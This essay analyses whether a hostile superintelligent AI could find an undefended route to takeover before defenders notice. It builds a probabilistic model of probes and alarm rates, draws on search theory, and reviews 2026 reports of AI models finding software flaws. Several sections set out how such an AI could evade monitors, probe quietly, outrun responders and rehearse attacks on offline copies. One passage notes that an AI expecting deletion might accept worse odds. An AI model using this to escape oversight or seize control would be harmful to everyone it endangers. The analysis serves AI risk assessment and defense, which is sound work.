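# How costly it is for a superhuman AI to find an undefended route

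## What is the attacker looking for, and what does it not know?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far surpasses every human at almost every mental task. Some researchers expect that such a system would take over the world if its goals conflicted with human survival. One reason they give for expecting it to succeed is the weakest-link argument from computer security: defenders have to protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one that they missed. The strength of this argument depends partly on how the attacker finds that way in and how much effort the search takes, which its proponents discuss only briefly.

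The best-known recent argument for expecting such a takeover is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book includes a story in which an AI named Sable escapes its developers and defeats humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, observes in *Book Review* that the AI often tries several tactics at once and needs only one of them to work, no matter which. Yudkowsky and Soares also draw a lesson from computer security. In Mowshowitz's summary, an attacker with enough time and resources will find the one scenario out of billions in which the attack succeeds. They apply this lesson mainly to the safeguards that developers build around AI, while MIRI's essay *The Problem* applies it directly to takeover. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare and attempt many approaches at once, and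 "only one of them needs to work". It adds that people could anticipate a hundred new lines of attack and still miss most of the possibilities.

None of these writers claims to know which approach would work, or thinks they need to. AI Frontiers, an online publication, explains in its *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that anyone can be sure the chess program Stockfish will beat a human player without being able to predict any of its moves. The comparison is fair up to a point, but both chess players can see every piece, while an attacker may face defenses it cannot see.

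The weakest-link argument is that there are many ways to take over and defenders will leave at least one of them open, so the attacker will get through. This conclusion also requires the attacker to find the open way before somebody finds the attacker. Yudkowsky himself relies on the difficulty of doing so in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he considers a friendly AI that its makers have told to destroy the world's advanced computer chips. He warns that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at such a thing, "because people will notice", and people would notice a hostile AI's failed tries too.

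Mowshowitz, who defends the book, lists the failure of humans to notice Sable and react together as one of the story's "hard steps", where a reader may reasonably object. He guesses that plenty of people would suspect something but that this would change little. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same story, arguing that better security or more attention to warning signs could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it gets past.

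### The burglar's problem

A burglar wants jewelry and can choose from twenty houses on a street. Some of the houses have alarms that he cannot see. A *route* is any way of reaching his goal, such as going through a door or window or talking a cleaner into lending him a key. A *gap* is a route that no working defense covers when he uses it, such as an unlocked back window in a house whose owner forgot to switch on the alarm that night.

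Suppose exactly one house on the street has a gap. The owners have then failed to close every route, so the weakest-link argument applies to them, but the burglar still has to find the gap. If he has no idea which house it is and tries them in random order, he will try nine or ten wrong houses on average before he reaches the right one.

*Reconnaissance* is everything the burglar does to learn which routes are open. In *passive reconnaissance*, he learns from public records, copies and inference, without touching the houses. He can study floor plans in old sale listings, practice at home on the model of lock that the builder fitted along the whole street, or work out from somebody's holiday photographs that a house is empty. A *probe* is an action on the real target that tests whether a route is open, such as turning a door handle. Unlike passive reconnaissance, a probe can set off an *alarm*,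 a signal that tells the defender a probe may have taken place. The alarm might be a siren, a silent message to a security firm or a neighbor's phone call. The owner may still sleep through it or mistake its cause. In the story of Sable, as Kraus points out, intelligence agencies detect the AI's cyberattacks but blame human hackers each time.

For a hostile AI, the routes would include software flaws, persuadable officials and poorly guarded laboratories. Most of these routes take more than one step. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer networks and nine that defenders do. The attackers' list includes "Attackers only need one success", and the defenders' list includes the opposing argument that attackers must penetrate all defenses. An intruder may have to communicate with a machine without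 triggering the firewall, install software without triggering the antivirus program and then move data out without triggering the monitoring for unusual behavior, and a misstep at any stage could end the attack.

One exception was Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected many websites. It exposed other users' private information in a single step, because the sites had put few defenses in front of servers that the public was meant to reach. But when a route has several stages, the attacker has to know about all of them, and finding one stage undefended teaches it little about the next.

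### What the attacker does not know

An attacker may not know which defenses exist. Some are easy to guess, since most offices have a firewall, but it is harder to guess what a defender monitors. Lohn notes that defenders can observe almost anything on their own networks but have far too many machines and processes to observe everything, so they choose what to watch. Even an attacker that knows what a competent defender should watch does not know what a particular defender is watching.

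A defense can exist without working, and the attacker sometimes ends up knowing more than the defender about whether it works. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once ran the offensive hacking team at the US National Security Agency, as saying that his team got to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. The owners knew which technologies they had meant to use, which were not always the ones his team found in use. Joyce attributed this to the time his team spent on the particular network, so his remark is evidence that attackers can overcome their ignorance, but that doing so takes time.

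The attacker also doesn't know who is monitoring the target at a given moment or how quickly they will act. An outsider can make a fair guess from the target's size, because large organizations often have security staff working around the clock and small ones usually can't afford them. That guess, like anything else the attacker has learned about the defenses, may soon be out of date. Lohn describes how defenders could change their settings in a crisis, so that an intruder can't reach a foothold when it is needed. Defenders can also slow an attack, for instance by holding large file transfers until a person approves them.

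Finally, an apparent gap may be a *decoy*, a fake target or gap that the defender planted to expose or mislead the attacker. MIRI doubts that such tricks would work on a superintelligence, because intelligence includes the ability to notice and investigate contradictions. It gives an example from May 2024, when Anthropic altered its model Claude to bring the Golden Gate Bridge into every answer. Claude sometimes noticed that its replies made no sense and tried to correct them.

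That is weak evidence about decoys. An obsession with a bridge conflicts with nearly everything else a model has learned, but a decoy like an unlocked window doesn't, since people do leave windows unlocked. Lohn reports that AI systems of every category can be made to see things that are not there, and that more complex systems have historically offered more ways to deceive them. He is writing about AI that defends networks, but an attacking AI also has to interpret what it sees. Nobody knows whether the historical pattern would hold for a mind far beyond today's systems.

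### Four costs of searching

*Money and time* are the most familiar resources an attack uses. According to Lohn, an attack on a network often passes through stages that depend on one another, and the attacker may need to do reconnaissance both before getting in and at later stages. If any part of a campaign remains slow, so does the whole. He mentions a suggestion that Russian cyberattacks in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine were limited because the attackers had too little time to prepare. AI might shorten such preparations from months to weeks or days. The cost in money is unclear. In earlier work, Lohn and his co-authors showed estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million.

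Cheap intelligence would lower this cost for defenders too. Richard Socher, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, bases an argument on this in *AI Safety Paradox*. Suppose a system can be attacked in N ways, where N is large but finite. If each attack costs c to defend against and the defender has a budget of B, the defender can cover B/c attacks. With 10,000 possible attacks and an illustrative budget of $10 million, the defender can cover them all once each defense costs $1,000 or less. Socher accepts that the argument fails if N is infinite, or if costs fall steeply for attackers but not for defenders. MIRI would presumably dispute that anyone could list every possible attack. The model also uses the same c for defending against an attack and carrying it out. It therefore treats finding a gap as purely a matter of spending and leaves out the attacker's risk of getting caught.

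The attacker's main worry is exposure, because every probe may raise an alarm that may lead back to it. Lohn notes that attacking at scale creates more chances of discovery, and that each discovery can help defenders trace the attacks to their source and disrupt the equipment behind them, which stops future attacks as well as current ones. A defender can easily scan a gigabyte of its own software for flaws, but an intruder that has already broken in risks detection whether it scans that gigabyte on the victim's machines or sends it elsewhere.

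This complicates MIRI's picture of many takeover attempts at once. Lohn agrees that simultaneous attacks help an attacker who does not care which target falls. For example, someone who attacks a town's police station, dam, power grid and fire department together is more likely to break into at least one. But if the same AI is behind every attempt, defenders who trace one back to it may move against the AI itself, which would also endanger the attempts nobody had noticed.

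An attacker can also *lose the route* without getting caught. If a homeowner finds scratches around a window and fits a bolt, the burglar can no longer use that window. Hackers speak of "burning" a capability when they let defenders see it and adapt, and Lohn notes that attackers may delay some stages of an attack to avoid this. Defenders also share what they discover, often automatically through antivirus updates, so a technique that fails against one target may stop working against thousands. Some flaws, such as those in hardware, are difficult to patch even after defenders discover them.

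The remaining cost is that of *acting on a false belief*. The attacker may mistake a covered route for a gap, or pass over a real gap because it looks guarded. Such a mistake can be serious even when the search raised no alarm, since the attacker may commit everything to a plan that depends on it. An attacker can lower its risk of exposure by probing less, but it then acts on more untested beliefs, any of which may be wrong.

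### Can the attacker think instead of looking?

Yudkowsky and Soares have reason to expect that a superintelligence would avoid most of these difficulties, because it would work out what it needs to know from what it already has. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky argues that minds much smarter than human ones would learn from less evidence, and that the theoretical limit is very high: each bit of information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. At that limit, five yes-or-no clues can pick out one house in twenty, and twenty clues can pick out one route among a million. Trying a door usually reveals much less, because a wrong door rules out only one house. A better thinker would look for facts that rule out half the street, and might find them in records that the burglar never thought to read.

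The book makes a similar claim about biochemistry. Kraus quotes it as predicting that a superintelligence would "squeeze every drop of information" out of existing observations, rely on advanced simulations and build its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty. He accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make the hardest inventions easy, especially for an AI only moderately beyond human ability. MIRI grants that tests take time and that a civilization thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster. It expects a superintelligence to work as the designers of space probes do, using careful plans and cheap simulations instead of slow, expensive tests.

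Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes in the book to argue that humans will fail to make a superintelligence safe, since, as Kraus relates, engineers often discover a probe's defects only after launch. Even careful designers meet surprises in flight because no test on Earth matches the conditions in space. By the same reasoning, an AI that plans a takeover from records and simulations faces some of the same risk, and it too may have only one try. The AI would be a far better designer than any human, which could greatly reduce the risk, but the analogy gives no reason to assume the risk is zero.

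The opposite expectation is that an attacker must interact with the world to learn about it. Schneier (2021), in *When AIs Start Hacking*, argues that before an AI can find a new way to exploit a system, somebody has to put the system's rules and goals into a form that a computer can use, and the AI needs feedback on how well it is doing. Chess comes with all of this. Most human institutions are full of ambiguity, which Schneier considers a defense, though only in the near term. His argument also applies to MIRI's example of AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about Go to surpassing every human player in three days, without studying any human games. The program could play against itself any number of times, under rules that were complete and correct. A hostile AI could likewise practice against a copy of its target, but only as far as the copy matched the original, and the copy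 might not include a guard's habits or last week's change of settings.

Each expectation fits some routes better than others. Lohn notes that anyone can search the public code of open-source software for flaws without sending anything to a victim's machines. A superhuman AI would have most of what it needs for that search. But whether a particular victim runs the flawed version, and whether someone is watching it, are facts about that victim that may have left no evidence elsewhere. The two views also predict different behavior. If inference can replace contact, AI attackers should need fewer probes as they improve, and decoys should stop catching them. Otherwise, even very capable attackers should keep setting off alarms wherever the facts they need are hidden.

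## What sets the odds of finding a gap before an alarm?

An attacker has to probe to learn whatever it can't work out in advance, and any failed probe may end the attack. Its chances depend on how often its probes find a gap and how often its failed probes get it caught. The model below is an original illustration of how these two rates combine. It is not a published result, and its numbers are hypothetical.

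Suppose an attacker faces an unlimited number of routes and tries them one at a time. Each route is open with probability p, independently of the others. If a route is open, the attacker gets in and the search ends. If it is closed, with probability d someone notices and permanently shuts the attacker out of every route. Otherwise, the attacker tries the next one.

The quantity d is the *effective alarm rate*, the chance that a failed probe both raises an alarm and leads someone to stop the attacker. If a burglar alarm rings at half of all wrong doors, and the police catch the burglar one time in fifty that it rings, d is 1%. A perfect sensor would raise d to 2%. Keeping the old sensor and getting the police to catch him one time in five would raise it to 10%. A target full of sensors can have a low d if nobody acts on the alarms. The rate is also low for an attacker that is hard to stop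 once noticed, such as an AI with copies of itself on machines that the defender can't reach.

Call the attacker's overall chance of success S. It succeeds on the first probe with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it survives a miss and is back where it started, with the same chance S ahead of it. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If one route in a hundred is open and one miss in a thousand gets the attacker stopped, the attacker succeeds about 91% of the time. Its chance of success drops to 50% if one miss in a hundred gets it stopped, and to 9% if one in ten does. The table includes some other values of p.

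| Chance that a route is open | d = 0.1% | d = 1% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| p = 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| p = 20% | 99.6% | 96% | 71% |

When gaps are rare, the attacker's chance of success depends almost entirely on the ratio of d to p. Multiplying both by ten hardly changes that chance, which is why 50% appears for two different pairs of values. The number of gaps matters much less than one might expect from the weakest-link argument. With a thousand routes and p at 1%, the chance that defenders have left at least one open is more than 99.99%. Yet if d is 10%, they still stop the attacker about ten times out of eleven, because its search lasts nine probes on average and finding a gap would take about a hundred.

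An attacker that uses more computation only to try routes a thousand times faster will succeed or get caught a thousand times sooner, with the same odds. Its odds improve if it can use the computation to choose better routes. If it models the target well enough that one in five of the routes it selects is open, then at d = 10% its chance of success rises from 9% to 71%. For it to succeed 95% of the time at the same alarm rate, about two-thirds of the routes it selects would have to be open. If every miss set off an alarm, S would equal p, because the attacker would get only one guess. The attacker could also use its intelligence to make each probe less noticeable, which lowers d.

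Defenders can also change this ratio. Socher argues that cheap intelligence will let them find and close every route, which would reduce p to zero, and expects them to have the larger budget in most cases. They would benefit long before they closed every gap. If they closed nine in ten of the remaining gaps, p would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and at d = 1% the attacker's chance would fall from 50% to 9%. Raising d tenfold instead would have the same effect on the attacker's chance.

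### Long plans and slow responders

A takeover would probably take more than one such search. An AI might have to find a way out of its developer's network, then a source of money, then a laboratory that will fill its orders. If a plan needs five searches in a row and each succeeds half the time, all five succeed about 3% of the time. If each succeeds 91% of the time, the plan works 62% of the time. Spare routes at each stage don't improve these figures, which already assume the attacker can try as many routes as it likes until someone stops it. For the plan to have an even chance, each search has to succeed 87% of the time. With p at 1%, that requires an effective alarm rate of about 0.15%.

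The attacker gains if responders hesitate. Suppose staff take ten minutes to act on an alarm that will end the attack, and the attacker probes every six seconds. The attacker can then make 100 more probes. With p at 1%, the chance that at least one of them finds a gap is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At d = 10%, the extra probes raise the attacker's total chance from 9% to about 67%, provided it can also use the gap before anyone shuts it out.

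Raw speed does help. An attacker ten times as fast would make 1,000 probes in the same ten minutes and almost certainly find a gap. Launching many attempts at once, as MIRI expects a superintelligence to do, has a similar effect, because an alarm from one attempt comes too late to prevent the others. Defenders could cancel a tenfold gain in speed by responding in one minute instead of ten, which may mean letting software cut off access before a person looks at the alarm.

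### Which route to try first

Real routes differ in how likely they are to be open and how risky they are to test. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a standard economic model of such choices. Pandora faces several closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward, and she knows only how likely the various amounts are. She pays a fee to open each box, and opening it may take time. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward she finds.

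Weitzman assigns each box a *reservation price*, which is the reward the searcher would need to hold already for opening that box to be only just worthwhile. Under his rule, she always opens the closed box with the highest reservation price next, and stops once she has found a reward larger than the reservation price of every box still closed.

The rule can favor trying a long shot first. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. After discounting for time, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The company still does slightly better by starting with omega (56.3) than with alpha (55.9), because success with omega makes alpha unnecessary. *Recent Developments in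 Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, offers the intuition that the searcher learns more about what to do next by trying the long shot first.

An attacker that needs only one way in has an easier problem, because every gap leads to the same prize, R. If a route costs c to test and is open with probability p, its reservation price is R − c/p. The attacker should therefore next test the route with the highest chance of success per dollar, and continue as long as pR is greater than c. If the prize is control of the world, almost any fee is worth paying, so an attacker that risked only money would hardly ever have a reason to stop. The weakest-link argument is most convincing for such an attacker.

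In a footnote, Weitzman also allows for a "catastrophic accident" that wipes out all rewards and ends the search, which resembles an attacker getting caught. Suppose the only downside of testing a route is that a failed probe causes the accident with probability d. At the reservation price z, the attacker is indifferent between keeping z and testing the route. A hit gains it R − z and an accident loses it z, so p(R − z) = (1 − p)dz. Solving for z gives R × p/(p + (1 − p)d), which is the prize multiplied by the chance of success in the simple model.

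This accounts for what the attacker gives up by attacking, which the simple model leaves out. Pandora can keep whatever she had before she opened any boxes, unless she loses that in the accident too. By the same rule, an AI with a 9% chance of success should start probing only if it values a takeover about eleven times as much as what it would keep by staying quiet. With a 50% chance, it needs to value a takeover only twice as much. An AI that expects its developers to retrain or delete it soon has little to lose and might accept much worse odds.

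The closest published match to the attacker's problem is Lidbetter's *Search and Rescue in the Face of Uncertain Threats* (2019). In it, a searcher looks for prisoners among a finite number of places, each with a known risk that the enemy will capture the searcher too. Lidbetter knew of no earlier search game in which the searcher could be captured. With a single prisoner, the searcher should search the places in descending order of the chance that the prisoner is there multiplied by the odds of avoiding capture there. Agnetis and colleagues had already found the same ordering for a machine that may break down during any of its jobs.

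Suppose house A has a 10% chance of holding the prisoner and a 5% risk of capture, while house B has a 30% chance and a 30% risk. A scores 0.10 × 95/5 = 1.9 and B scores 0.30 × 70/30 = 0.7, so the searcher should start with A, although the prisoner is three times as likely to be in B. Lidbetter also models a chance of finding the prisoner alive that shrinks with every step, as a gap may close while an attacker is looking elsewhere. If that chance shrinks by 20% per step, B becomes the better place to start. An attacker that expects defenders to close gaps quickly therefore has reason to take more risk early.

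### Where the simple model goes wrong

Routes into the same target usually *share defenses*. For example, one team may install all the software updates, and one company may answer all the alarms. Suppose one target in ten is careless and leaves 10% of its routes open, while the other nine leave none open. On average, 1% of routes are still open, but at d = 1% an attacker that picks a target at random and stays with it succeeds only 9% of the time instead of 50%, because it has usually picked a target with no open routes. If it could identify the careless target beforehand, it would succeed 92% of the time.

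Sharing one alarm system across all probes helps the attacker if the system can fail for an entire search. Suppose it is down throughout one search in five and catches 12.5% of failed probes in the others, for an average of 10%. If each probe has a 1% chance of finding a gap, the attacker has a 26% chance of finding one before an alarm, compared with 9% if the system caught 10% of failed probes in every search. A defender with one excellent alarm system may therefore be worse off than its average alarm rate suggests.

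*The attacker also learns from failed probes.* Suppose the burglar is on a street of twenty houses, exactly one of which has a gap, and each wrong house he tries has a 10% chance of ending his search. The formula with p = 5% gives him a 34% chance of finding the gap, but his actual chance is 44%, because each house he rules out makes the remaining ones more likely to have it. After ten wrong houses, each of the others has a 10% chance of being the right one.

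Weitzman's rule assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the rest. He warned that the best strategy could be very complicated without this assumption, though he thought it plausible that one should favor a box whose contents reveal a lot about the others. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) extended the rule to searchers who learn as they go and found that reservation prices still give the best strategy for a large class of learning rules. Defenders can also learn from a failed probe. A homeowner who hears someone at the door may check the other locks and stay awake, which lowers p and raises d for the next attempt. The simple model keeps both fixed, so it can't show which side learns faster.

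The *supply of routes* is also finite. With n routes, the attacker's chance is the earlier formula multiplied by 1 − ((1 − p)(1 − d))^n. For twenty routes with p at 1% and d at 0.1%, the chance falls from 91% to 18%, because the attacker will probably run out of routes before it finds a gap. At d = 10%, the chance only falls from 9% to 8%, because an alarm would usually have ended the search long before the twentieth route. A short list of routes therefore helps a defender with poor alarms the most. The list may be short for a single building or network, but not for the whole world, where an attacker can move on to another target.

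Finally, a *successful entry may itself raise an alarm*. A burglar who climbs through an unwatched window can still be seen leaving with the jewelry. If one entry in ten leads someone to stop the attacker, its chance of success in each search falls by a tenth, from 91% to 82%. The effect is larger in a long plan, where the chance that five such searches in a row all succeed falls from 62% to 37%.

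### An attacker that can walk away

In the simple model, the attacker continues until it succeeds or somebody stops it. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, 2022) simulates an attacker that can also choose to leave. It takes over one machine per turn, and each move may set off an alert, though false alerts also occur. The defender sees only the number of alerts and shuts everything down when they reach a threshold. The attacker's score is the number of machines it holds if it leaves before the shutdown, and zero if it doesn't.

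The researchers tried 400 combinations of true and false alert rates, with a million trials of each. An attacker that knew both rates and could see the alert count scored 9.5 on average. One that knew the rates but couldn't see the count averaged 3.8. An attacker that knew neither the rates nor the count averaged 2.4, even though it had ten attempts to learn. Every move in this game captures a machine, so the scores measure how long an intruder can safely stay inside, not how easily it finds a way in. But they do show that knowing about the alarms can help an attacker a great deal, even when it can't switch them off.

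Planning by averages also often failed when alerts were rare. When both alert rates were only 1%, the attacker that couldn't see the count got away in 41% of its games, compared with 98% across all settings. It had planned for a long stay, and the alerts often came sooner than it expected. A superintelligence could allow for such variation by leaving earlier, but it would then gain less.

False alerts mattered little to the attacker unless they greatly outnumbered the true ones. With true alerts on 10% of moves and false ones on 1% of turns, the defender's threshold is one alert, which takes about nine turns to arrive on average. If false alerts occur on half of all turns, the threshold rises to five, but five alerts also take about nine turns. This defender never tires of counting alerts, but human staff who have to investigate each one may start to ignore them. False alerts would then lower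 the effective alarm rate.

### Defenders who wait for an attack

Defenders don't know where the gaps are either, but they can find them by waiting to see which ones attackers exploit. Böhme and Moore (2010) call the resulting pattern the *iterated weakest link*, in which attackers exploit the weakest point, defenders repair it, and attackers move on to the next. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined, but criminals began to use cloned cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud in purchases where the buyer never presents a card, such as online orders, rose much more than the banks had forecast.

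In one model, a defender faces 25 possible threats and decides in each round which to protect against. The attacker knows what every attack would cost and chooses the cheapest if it is profitable, while the defender can only estimate those costs. If the defender has to make all its investments at the start and its estimates are very poor, its best strategy is to protect nothing, and attacks occur in every round. If it can invest again later, it starts with seven defenses and adds others as attacks reveal where they are needed. Attacks then occur in about 16% of rounds.

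Waiting to add defenses can be more profitable even when the defender's estimates are fairly good. A defender with one chance to invest buys twelve defenses, suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds and earns a 31% return on its security spending. A defender that can add more later starts with nine and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earns a 53% return because it wastes less money on threats that never materialize. Böhme and Moore conclude that some successful attacks may be a side effect of sensible spending. They add that this policy is best for the defender's own finances but ignores the harm its weak security does to others.

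An attacker in this model knows from the start which link is weakest, so it doesn't have to search. The model is therefore a good fit for an AI that can work out everything in advance, but not for one that has to probe. If attackers had to search, defenders could also learn from failed probes and might repair a weak link before anyone broke through it.

The lesson for takeover depends on whether the defender survives the first successful attack. In Böhme and Moore's calculations, an attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn from several attacks. After a successful takeover, defenders would have no later round in which to invest, so they would have to learn from failed attempts, smaller attacks by weaker systems, or their own tests. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model by adding a stage before release in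 which developers test their own software for flaws. This testing leaves the defender less uncertain about its weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. An attacker that arrived after such work would face a lower p from its first probe.

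## How many gaps can an AI find without touching the target?

Anyone can obtain much of the software that the world's computers run. An attacker can install a copy of a program on its own machine and attack that copy as often as it likes without raising an alarm. In the simple model, d is zero on such a copy, so the attacker can continue until it finds an open route or has tried them all. The search requires only money and time.

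Open-source projects publish their *source code*, the instructions that programmers write, and an AI can read it for mistakes. Companies that keep their source code secret still send finished programs to customers, and an AI can analyze those programs offline. Public records help the AI guess which programs a particular victim uses. A job advertisement, for example, may ask for experience with a certain firewall.

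A flaw in a program is only a possible gap, because a particular target may not run the flawed version or may have another defense in front of it. AI models found an enormous number of flaws in 2026, but it is much less clear how many of them were gaps.

### Searching public code

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and asking the model to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw, and separate copies of the model began with the highest-rated files. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Starting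 with the most likely files is close to Weitzman's rule for tests that all cost the same.

Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes a much smaller search that Adam Kues, a security researcher, ran in July. (RCE stands for remote code execution, or running one's own commands on somebody else's computer.) Kues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a clean copy of WordPress, which runs an estimated 500 million websites, and told it to use up to four agents for at least six hours. The model found a way for a stranger to read a site's database. Kues then asked whether this could lead to full control of the site, and about four hours later the model had found a way. He confirmed the first step on a standard WordPress site he had set up himself.

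OpenAI ran the largest of these searches in October, on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in Android phones and cloud servers. The search cost $1.2 million, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group of agents selected the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours, and a third reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated virtual machines. The agents built working attacks for 948 distinct flaws, each giving an ordinary user complete control of the machine. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, compares this search with a smaller one from July.

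The table also includes the security startup depthfirst's search of FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. AI Central's newsletter article *Examine Your Assumptions* reports the result.

| Software searched | Size of the search | Main result | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system | 1,000 runs | A 27-year-old flaw that lets a stranger crash the machine, and several dozen other findings | Under $20,000 | Carlini and colleagues |
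| FFmpeg | Several hundred runs | A 16-year-old flaw and several others | About $10,000 | Carlini and colleagues |
| FFmpeg, in June | 1.5 million lines of code | 21 unknown flaws | About $1,000 | AI Central |
| WordPress | Up to four agents, about ten hours | Full control of a standard site | About $25 | Searchlight Cyber |
| Linux kernel, in July | Not stated | 166 ways for an ordinary user to take full control | $513,690 | ENTER.CO |
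| Linux kernel, in October | 2.8 million lines of code | 948 ways for an ordinary user to take full control | $1,213,430 | Markovic |

The lowest prices in such reports are misleading because they leave out failed searches. Carlini and colleagues point out that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed. The $25 for WordPress also covers only a successful search. *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an essay by the security consultancy TrustedSec, notes that someone else could point the same model at the same code and find nothing. But even if only one $25 attempt in a thousand succeeded, a success would cost $25,000 on average, far less than the $500,000 that Kues says brokers pay for one.

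OpenAI's figures are more useful because they cover a whole search, including failed attempts. Each working attack cost about $1,280 in October, down from about $3,100 in July. These costs are unlikely to deter a well-funded attacker from searching public code.

The attacker may not need the best model or any expertise. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a search that uses OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model and can go through a thousand files in ten minutes. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, took six hours with two free models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 sites.

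### How far to trust the totals

Most of the largest numbers come from companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the flaws they checked to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical.

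In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier calls something about the data "fishy" because developers had fixed almost none of the flaws. He criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details and rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do.

Anthropic says few flaws have been fixed because people can't check, report and repair them as fast as the model finds them. By May, developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. VulnCheck, a security company, found that after five months only 9.8% of the project's findings had reached the people who maintain the software, and that those people had fixed 202. This supports Anthropic's account of a backlog, but doesn't show how many of the remaining findings are real.

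Developers have confirmed some of these flaws by fixing them. Mozilla fixed 271 that it found in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and Linux developers had already fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in OpenAI's total by the end of its ten-day analysis. Even if the companies' totals are several times too high, an attacker would have plenty of flaws to choose from.

Some evidence also suggests that no single search comes close to finding everything. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a test in which Echo, a security vendor, ran three models on the same open-source code. The models produced 446 reports, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates and false or irrelevant reports. Only one of these issues was found by all three models, and 100 were each found by only one model.

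The small overlap in Echo's test suggests that many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, and if few fish in a second catch are marked, the lake probably holds many more. But the overlap may be small simply because the models are good at finding different kinds of flaws. Either way, a defender that has run one model over its code can't assume that a hostile AI that searches differently will find nothing new.

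Separate teams may be more likely to find the same flaw when it is very serious. According to AI Central, two teams using different models found the same pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, within days of each other. An attacker that saved such a flaw for later could lose the chance to use it if someone else reported it.

How quickly an AI would lose the route depends on who maintains the software and who installs the fixes. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds in open-source code take two weeks to fix on average, and users may take much longer to install the new version. WordPress was much faster with a flaw that Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes as the first critical one of its kind in WordPress's core in nearly a decade. It released a fix on July 17 and forced the update onto affected sites. Even so, Tenable reports that working attacks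 appeared in public within hours, and that security firms confirmed real intrusions. A hostile AI that had already found the flaw on its own copy of WordPress could have attacked before the fix was released.

### Flaws that open no door

An outsider can't always exploit a real flaw. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that someone could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any of them into a successful attack, because Linux has several layers of defense. Its only successful attacks required an existing account on the machine. OpenAI's 948 attacks on Linux have the same limitation.

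Such attacks still make a long plan easier. OpenAI concludes, in a passage that ENTER.CO quotes, that organizations should treat a limited account on an unpatched machine as equivalent to full control if the attacker has enough resources. In the earlier plan of five searches that each succeed half the time, using copies to solve two in advance with near certainty would raise the attacker's overall chance of success from 3% to 12.5%. Almost all of the remaining risk of failure would come from the three stages it can't rehearse.

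Studying a copy of the target's software sometimes does reveal a way in from outside. After several hours of scanning the operating system FreeBSD, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and built an attack that gives a stranger complete control of servers running a particular file-sharing service. The usual protections happened not to apply to that code. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the flaw as harmless if the model hadn't tried to exploit it. Trying an attack on a copy therefore makes the attacker less likely to act on a false belief.

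### A test on a copy of a defended system

An attacker targeting a real organization would face the organization's own code, settings and monitoring as well as public programs. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, searched all of these together. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which targeted a *staging* copy of the cloud platform where AISI's researchers work. Engineers use this separate copy to try out changes. It held no real data, but its defenses and monitoring exactly matched those of the live platform.

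AISI assumed that the attacker already had the access of an ordinary researcher. The attacker's aim was to get past the limits on that access and reach other people's data or login credentials. AISI's teams tried three methods with a range of models:

- *Reading the source code.* A commercial coding agent reviewed AISI's private code for security problems.
- *Automated probing.* An AI agent worked on its own inside the staging copy and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see.
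- *Probing with a human partner.* A security researcher directed the model, approved each action before it ran and pursued the most promising leads by hand.

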